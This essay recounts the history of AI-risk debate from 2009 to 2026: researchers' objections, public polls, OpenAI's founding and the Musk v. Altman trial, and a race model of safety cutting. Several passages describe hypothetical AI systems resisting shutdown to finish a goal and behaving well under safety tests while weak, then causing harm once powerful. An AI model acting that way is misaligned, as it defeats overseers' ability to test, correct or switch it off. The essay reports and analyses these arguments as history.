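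**Oren Etzioni**, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought the warnings confused intelligence with autonomy. In UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he said that expecting AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations, and that current programs couldn't pass a science test for nine-year-olds. But the machine in Russell's argument pursues only the purpose its designers gave it. Etzioni would have had a stronger case if he had argued that people would never give a capable machine the freedom to act. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had disagreed about that in 2012.

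In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* repeated Etzioni's remarks and opened by noting that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. Russell, Legg and Hassabis, who were AI researchers, had also raised concerns about the risks.

**Yann LeCun**, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, came closest to answering the argument itself. He told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) later traced the survival instinct to evolution, which AI had never gone through. According to Parlons Futur, Russell disputed LeCun's claim that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves. The Next Web (2019) reported, when the dispute resumed, Russell's argument that a robot could resist being switched off simply because it wanted to fetch coffee, even without a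 survival instinct.

LeCun gave five answers. The first was that the robot would lose its reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. The second was that only very stupid people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. In the City A.M. article *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, he allowed that catastrophe was not impossible, but said that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". His first answer still leaves the robot with a reason to resist being switched off until it has finished, and Bostrom's paperclip example suggests that a machine might never be sure it had finished.

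LeCun and Russell's real disagreement was over the second answer. LeCun thought any competent engineer would choose a safe goal, while Russell thought nobody yet knew how to write one down. They could not settle this in 2015 because no machine was capable enough to test it.

**Yoshua Bengio** objected to the publicity as well as the argument. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), he worried that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. The article also suggested that the claims might drive away students and investors.

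In TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), Russell complained that his critics wrongly thought machines would be a threat only if they became conscious. That criticism applies to Etzioni's calculator argument and to much of what researchers had told Alexander Kruel a few years earlier. It applies only partly to LeCun, and not to Ng, who mainly disagreed about timing.

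### Sixty-six emails in Montreal

In early 2015 Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, according to David Krueger, whose views on extinction had startled his fellow students in Montreal. Bengio then emailed his research group about the broadcast and attached an article criticising the open letter. Krueger recalls him saying that such worries came from people who "read too much science fiction".

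Krueger wrote back that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the research priorities document lacked urgency, probably because its authors wanted wide support, but pointed out that it was darker than the article had suggested. He quoted its passage on machines that would rationally avoid being switched off, and added that nobody had yet found a satisfactory solution. He also argued that political change might matter more than research, because competing companies and nations would take the immediate benefits of AI and ignore the long-term risks.

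His email drew 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. The group also argued in person. Krueger best remembers Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. The example shows that brain size alone does not produce intelligence, but Bostrom's argument never required that it did.

Krueger has published his own email but not Bengio's, and he thinks he has since been proved right. His count of the replies still shows that by early 2015 members of a leading deep-learning laboratory had read a version of the argument that included machines resisting shutdown, and had debated it at length. According to Krueger, Bengio soon came to agree that the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it, but thought other problems were more pressing. In January 2016, however, MIT Technology Review introduced an interview with Bengio, *Will Machines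 Eliminate Us?* (2016), by saying that people who worried about dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science.

### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Etzioni tried to show that most experts agreed with him. He sent one question to 193 fellows of AAAI, an honour for distinguished AI researchers, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it:

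| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review published his article under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

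Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted the answer of one of the field's most worried researchers as evidence that researchers weren't worried. The poll does suggest that few distinguished researchers expected superintelligence soon, and that three-quarters of those who replied thought it would come eventually.

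### What the public knew

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz collected passages about AI from the New York Times between 1986 and 2016, and had online workers judge how optimistic each one was and which hopes or fears it raised. Coverage grew sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

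That fear could come from Russell's essay or from a film. LeCun complained that news stories about AI used to always carry a picture of the Terminator, though he thought this was becoming less common, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. A reader who saw such a picture above a serious account of a badly specified goal might remember only the picture.

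Pollsters began asking about the danger at about the same time. In April 2015 Monmouth University asked about 1,000 American adults how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. In a 2016 YouGov poll of about 2,000 British adults for the British Science Association, 36 percent thought AI was a threat to humanity's long-term survival. These shares are large for an idea that most researchers considered far-fetched, but neither poll asked people why they were worried, so we can't tell whether their worry came from films like *The Terminator* or books like *Superintelligence*.

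Baobao Zhang and Dafoe asked more careful questions in June 2018, when YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human, then asked how it would affect humanity. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", another 22 percent thought it would be bad on balance, and 26 percent expected it to be good. The extinction figure is much lower than Monmouth's 44 percent, partly because Zhang and Dafoe asked what people expected, while Monmouth had asked whether they were worried about something that could happen.

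The public also expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than Ng or Etzioni did. The median respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave it a 54 percent chance of arriving within ten years.

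## OpenAI is founded to rival Google, 2015 to 2018

In May 2015, a few months after the open letter on AI research, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that they try to build general AI before Google did. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Both men had said publicly that AI might destroy humanity. They launched OpenAI that December.

The founders' private reasoning is unusually well documented because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and the court released many of their messages. OpenAI published others to defend itself, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the two sets. The messages are better evidence of what the founders thought at the time than anything they said later, but both sides had an interest in which ones became public, and some passages are still blacked out.

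### The quarrel with Page

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had been a close friend. In 2014 Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, according to Fortune (2023). Musk often stayed at Page's house, where he kept talking late at night about the dangers of AI. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson writes in *The control key* (2023) that Page dismissed them.

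The argument came to a head at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. According to Metz and colleagues, Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk gave a harsher version in court in 2026. He testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Reuters, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026).

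Sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought machines would not take over, at least not for a very long time. Page seems to have thought that they might, and not to have minded. Better safety research could not settle his disagreement with Musk, because an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still replace humanity if its owner approved. Musk therefore had reason to care who owned the technology, as well as how carefully they built it.

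"The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk testified. The dates make this doubtful. Isaacson puts the party in 2013, two years before Altman proposed the laboratory. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015 when he testified. Metz and colleagues put the party in July 2015, but Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by 24 June. The quarrel may explain why he was receptive, but in the emails, at least, the idea came from Altman.

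### Altman's proposal

In two blog posts in early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wanted governments to regulate the development of such AI, ideally in a way that slowed bad developers and sped up good ones.

He wrote to Musk on 25 May that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, with some kind of non-profit ensuring that the technology belonged to the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

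A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also planned a public letter on regulation, but wanted to get the laboratory going before releasing it. Musk wrote back, "Agree on all".

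The emails support part of Demis Hassabis's complaint that Musk double-crossed him. They show that Musk had agreed to help start a competitor seven weeks before he attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board.

### Recruiting and the launch

Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent the first job offers in November. Each offered a salary of $175,000 and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. Other companies paid far more. Facebook was paying $800,000 a year to one researcher OpenAI wanted to hire, and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million.

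Brockman had planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told him to announce a commitment of $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote.

On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. He told Musk that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" at the field's main conference. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, promised that day to leave Google. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him after that.

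OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents with the world, and spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion pledged to it in the next few years. Donations came to far less than $1 billion. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave under $45 million and all other donors together gave over $90 million. In a February 2016 email listed by The Tech Emails Files, Altman had asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years.

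OpenAI began competing with DeepMind for researchers before it opened. The day after the launch, it raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. By February, Musk was telling Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, or OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

### The founders' argument

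Nobody wrote the case for OpenAI down as a formal argument. From the emails and Musk's testimony, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build AGI, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. Unless a new competitor appears, Google will probably build it first.
3. Nobody should trust Google to control AGI alone.
4. A competitor that cares more about safety and about sharing the benefits should therefore exist, and should try to get there first.

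Altman did not tell Musk why he thought AGI was unstoppable. Even if he was right, a new laboratory could make AGI arrive sooner, leaving less time to work out how to control it. None of the founders mentioned this risk in the released emails from 2015.

They had better grounds for expecting Google to lead. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He told his co-founders in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build human-level AI yet because several key ideas were missing.

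The founders distrusted Page because he seemed indifferent to human extinction, and Hassabis because they thought he might end up with too much power. Musk wrote of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Brockman later told Musk that they too feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", though they offered no evidence that he wanted one.

Hassabis hoped to have a single careful team far ahead. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes the plan as reaching AGI first and then using the lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo wasn't at OpenAI when it began, but his account explains why the two sides found each other so threatening. A large lead gives one developer time to be careful, but also a great deal of power. OpenAI's founders wanted to reduce that power by adding a competitor,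 which would also leave less time for safety work.

This makes the last step the weakest. Brockman defended it in March 2016, when a fact checker from the magazine Wired asked whether OpenAI believed in putting powerful AI in as many hands as possible. He said that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he didn't claim to have all the answers. This might work against a malicious person if defending against AI is about as easy as attacking with it. It does little about the problem Omohundro and Russell had described, in which the developer means well but can't control the machine, because having more developers with the same problem doesn't make AI any safer.

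### Should AI be open?

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk a link to it and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

Sutskever summarised the objection to OpenAI publishing everything it knows. If AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, an unscrupulous group with enough computers can use OpenAI's published work, skip the safety precautions and finish first.

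He didn't dispute this, and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

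OpenAI disclosed some of this. Brockman told the Wired fact checker that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He didn't mention recruitment. Musk testified ten years later that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit", but he had accepted limits on openness in an email within a month of the launch.

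Bostrom examined the effects of openness in a paper he circulated in 2016 and published in 2017. He thought that openness would probably do good in the short term, and that it would make it harder for one group to monopolise AI. But it could also make the competition closer. If rivals can copy the leader's work straight away, the leader has no time to spare for precautions and falls behind if it uses any safety method that slows development.

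A company can also release models openly to hold back competitors. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as the GPT-3 model OpenAI had built in 2020. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit.

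### The price of competing

In 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas from top people. He changed his mind while OpenAI was teaching a program to play the video game Dota 2. In June 2017 he explained that, until recently, more computers had let a laboratory run more experiments but not much bigger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. He said new methods now let hundreds of chips work together on a single experiment, so a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much equipment as before to be competitive.

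In July he asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. Spending would have to grow exponentially, but he believed the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. Ten billion dollars was ten times the funding OpenAI had announced and more than 70 times what it raised as a non-profit.

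Sutskever thought that with the right algorithm they might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which was badly wrong. Forecasts like these made the negotiations that followed seem very important to the people involved.

### Who would control it

By mid-July, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. Brockman reported this to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk. When OpenAI's program beat leading players at one-on-one Dota in August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

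They spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. In its account of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Messages from the time support much of this. Brockman and Zilis discussed his insistence on 50 to 60 percent of the shares, and Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies in September.

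OpenAI's summary of Musk's position on control is less fair. It quotes him saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but leaves out the end of his sentence, "but this will change quickly". In the full email, which OpenAI also published, he proposed a board that would probably grow to 16 people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI also says that Musk told the others on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it doesn't provide a record of the call.

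Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. Then, on 20 September, they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control of the company would mean if it succeeded. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated being one. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

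They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and said his reasons kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. They also admitted that they hadn't raised the question of control earlier because the prospect of making money in two or three years had influenced their own decisions.

This was the same argument as the one against Google, but about Musk instead of Hassabis. It could apply to anyone who led the company, and the founders never found a person or a structure that all four of them trusted.

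Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. He told Zilis that the plan for a for-profit company had irked Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed.

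### Musk leaves

OpenAI still needed money and considered selling a cryptocurrency, which worried some of its safety staff. Musk rejected the idea in January 2018 because he thought it would destroy the company's credibility. The same day, he told his co-founders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, without counting computing power, and that Google could easily afford them. He also warned that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete and kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy every advance and use it on a larger scale. The founders had missed this in 2015. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research, and Musk agreed that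 no other plan had a chance of competing with Google.

Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI and keep it a non-profit if possible. He told Musk that they should put more effort into safety and make clear that they would not destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. In the same email he said OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

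According to OpenAI, its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February. By OpenAI's account, reported in Entrepreneur, he put its chance of success at zero and said he would build a competing AGI inside Tesla. He gave the same figure in an email that December and added, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Musk stayed on reasonable terms for a while. In April 2018 Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, and Musk answered "Sounds fine". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and would be controlled by the non-profit's board. The company limited investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. Microsoft invested later that year.

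### Musk v. Altman

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks. His lawyers wanted to question an expert about human extinction, but she limited the testimony.

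Musk also testified that he had been open to a small for-profit arm, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog" (Quartz, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the company he tried to create in 2017. Brockman and Sutskever wanted it to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, and Musk wanted most of the shares.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk was suing because he had lost a power struggle. Savitt said Musk had wanted "the keys to the kingdom", Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* (2026) reported. The emails show that Musk asked for initial control and left after failing to get the changes he wanted, but they can't show why he sued six years later.

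Musk's side also relied on a private diary Brockman kept in 2017. He wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk by converting it without him, and asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. These entries suggest that he cared about more than the mission, though he and Sutskever had admitted in their email that September that money mattered to them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported after two weeks that no document had settled the case, and quoted the judge saying it came down to whom the jurors believed.

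Fear of Google and DeepMind is the best-documented motive. Altman and Musk expressed it privately from 2015, years before either had a lawsuit to win, and Musk still did after he left. The wish to be first is almost as clear, since it appears in Altman's first email. Musk's concern for humanity and Altman's interest in power are harder to judge, because each man's opponents had reason to doubt him and his own statements aren't enough to settle the question.

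On 18 May a nine-person jury unanimously rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for about two hours, finding that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors decided that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, 2026, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations.

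The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and the verdict did not settle that either. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

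## Early warnings of a race and pledges against one, 2009 to 2018

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, analysed the danger of a race to build superhuman AI in 2009, six years before OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google to it. Others had predicted since the 1960s that competition would push people into building dangerous machines, but they gave the idea only a few sentences. Shulman and two colleagues later worked out mathematically when competitors would give up safety for speed. By 2018 leading AI developers had publicly promised not to race in that way.

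### Shulman on arms control

Some people who expected an intelligence explosion wanted regulation to slow AI down so that researchers would have time to make it safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

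He and Stuart Armstrong, who joined FHI at about that time, developed the comparison together. In an outline posted in April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that countries would gain more from a treaty on AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to agree on one.

They would gain more partly because a small lead in AI could matter so much. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and America's four years as the only nuclear power did not give it permanent control. But if AI made research a hundred times faster, a country that reached that point three months early could make 25 years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival started. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of many technological generations might let the leader safely disarm a rival that had nuclear weapons. Countries would then have a strong reason to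 hurry, whether they wanted that power or just didn't trust anyone else with it.

The other reason for a treaty was the risk of an accident during development. The country that came first would get most of the benefit while everyone in the world shared the risk, which would tempt countries to take chances. Shulman and Armstrong gave the example of adding computing power. This would speed up research by letting an AI system think faster or run in many copies at once, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. Safety tests might not reveal the danger, since a machine could behave well while it was weak and cause great harm once it was powerful. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the most optimistic or careless countries to take the lead.

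History gave little basis for predicting whether governments would build a decisive weapon that carried a substantial risk of killing everyone. Nobody had faced that choice with the atomic bomb, because its builders had calculated that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

A treaty would be difficult because AI has many other uses and AI research doesn't need rare radioactive materials. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. A government that cheated might also become too powerful to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that whoever won the race could enforce safety rules and let the world "go slow" from then on, but they recognised that the same power could support a permanent dictatorship.

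Shulman and Armstrong wrongly expected governments to race first, by starting an "AI Manhattan Project". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* notes that Sam Altman also thought governments would "out-resource any private company" once they took superhuman AI seriously. A reader of the 2011 outline asked Shulman whether he should also consider a corporate arms race, and joked that IBM might destroy humanity. The reader was closer to what happened over the next few years. Shulman and Armstrong also didn't foresee how much hardware the leading developers would need. By 2017 Ilya Sutskever was talking about spending billions of dollars on hardware, which makes AI projects easier to inspect because a building full of chips is easier to find than a small group of programmers.

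### The race model

In October 2013, three months before Google bought DeepMind, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can get ahead by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

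A team assigns a value of 1 to building a safe AI itself, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − *e* to a rival building a safe AI, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the rival lets it win, the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because there is a probability *s* of an outcome it values at 1 − *e*. To overtake, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and can expect almost *s* − Δ. So the rival has no reason to overtake as long as

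*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives *se* ≤ Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader can set *s* only as high as 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If *e* = 1, the leader can set *s* only as high as 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. The teams' skills are the same in both cases, but the risk is higher in the second because they mind losing to each other more.

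The teams could get there by small steps. With *e* = 0.5, suppose the leader starts out completely safe. The rival can expect 0.5 if it accepts defeat, but almost 0.8 if it cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and wins. The leader can win again by cutting its own safety slightly, and the rival can respond the same way. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because the rival then expects 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. By then the leader's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and the rival's from 0.5 to 0.2. Both would have been better off with an agreement that each could trust the other to keep, although neither misjudged the risk or wanted a disaster.

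### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The average gap between the best two teams is then µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

They also found that the danger depends on what the teams know. If *e* = 1 and µ = 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

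| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. When two such teams compete, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning too little to justify the extra risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety even if both are very capable.

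There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability makes little difference, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because at least one team will probably be capable enough to win without taking risks.

Armstrong and his colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest case, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If so, a race would become more dangerous as developers learned how close they were to success and to one another. Secrecy might limit that danger, but it would also make it harder for teams to trust one another enough to cooperate. Armstrong and his colleagues preferred to reduce enmity between teams and encourage them to merge.

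OpenAI's founders did nearly the opposite two years later, when they added a competitor because they distrusted Google. They might have answered that their distrust was justified. The model can't be used to check that, because it covers only the chance of an accident. Under the model, the outcome is a success even if the winner builds a perfectly controllable AI and uses it to rule the world.

The 2013 model also assumes that every team knows the true risk, whereas in 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had expected developers to disagree about the danger and the most optimistic ones to take the lead. Safety can only slow a team down in the modeled race, though real customers may refuse to buy an AI system that ignores instructions. The teams can't stop after a near miss, and no government can stop them. Armstrong and his co-authors also set aside teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win,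 and suggested later versions could include different levels of enmity and uncertainty about safety. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how a race could push well-informed teams to take risks they would all prefer to avoid.

### The danger of talking about a race

Four years later, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of an AI race was making one more likely. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they observed that people increasingly described AI as a race for strategic advantage, and not only when discussing its military uses. Ó hÉigeartaigh had discussed the 2013 model with Armstrong and his co-authors.

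In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the competition was real. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they warned that both the race and talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They considered how researchers could respond and how to describe AI in ways that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared a best-paper award at the conference on AI, ethics and society where they presented it.

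The 2013 model helps explain the worry. If a laboratory's leaders keep hearing that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, *e* may go up. If they believe the rival is closer than it is, they may cut safety to protect a lead that nobody is threatening. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American national security think tank CNAS, went further and called the "AI arms race" story mistaken about the risks and a source of new ones.

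Changing the language has a limited effect, though. Google and Baidu bid against each other for Geoffrey Hinton and his students because neural networks were improving their products, and they would probably have done so whatever anyone called the competition. Warnings are also hard to separate from race rhetoric. Shulman and Armstrong wanted to prevent an arms race, but they had to explain why a government might want to win one.

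### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The institute published 23 principles that at least 90 percent of the participants had supported. The one on "race avoidance" reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who was still on OpenAI's board, both signed the principles. The signatories therefore included leaders of the two laboratories whose rivalry was the clearest example of a race. By then, both men almost certainly knew that competition might make AI more dangerous.

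But the principle did not specify any safety standards or who would check that companies met them, and a company could try to be first without breaking it. That summer Musk and his co-founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise enough money to compete with Google.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in its April 2018 Charter. The company said it worried that developers might race each other in the last stages of building AGI and leave too little time for safety. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

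Few companies promise to help a competitor win. In the two-team model, such a promise could remove the danger completely, because a leader with no rival can choose full safety, *s* = 1. But the leader has to believe the promise before it decides how careful to be. The promise also reduces the danger much less if other teams keep racing. Suppose *e* = 1, OpenAI is 0.2 behind the leader, and a third team is 0.25 behind. If OpenAI drops out, the leader can raise its safety only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 percent.

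A project in the lead would have had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would stop. OpenAI did not explain who would judge whether another project was "value-aligned", and its founders had written privately that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". If they still believed this, DeepMind could not qualify, however far ahead it was. It was also unclear who would estimate another project's chance of success, or how they could do so if that project kept its progress secret. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves plenty of room to argue about how close anyone is. It also gave the two-year trigger only as an example of what a condition "might be".

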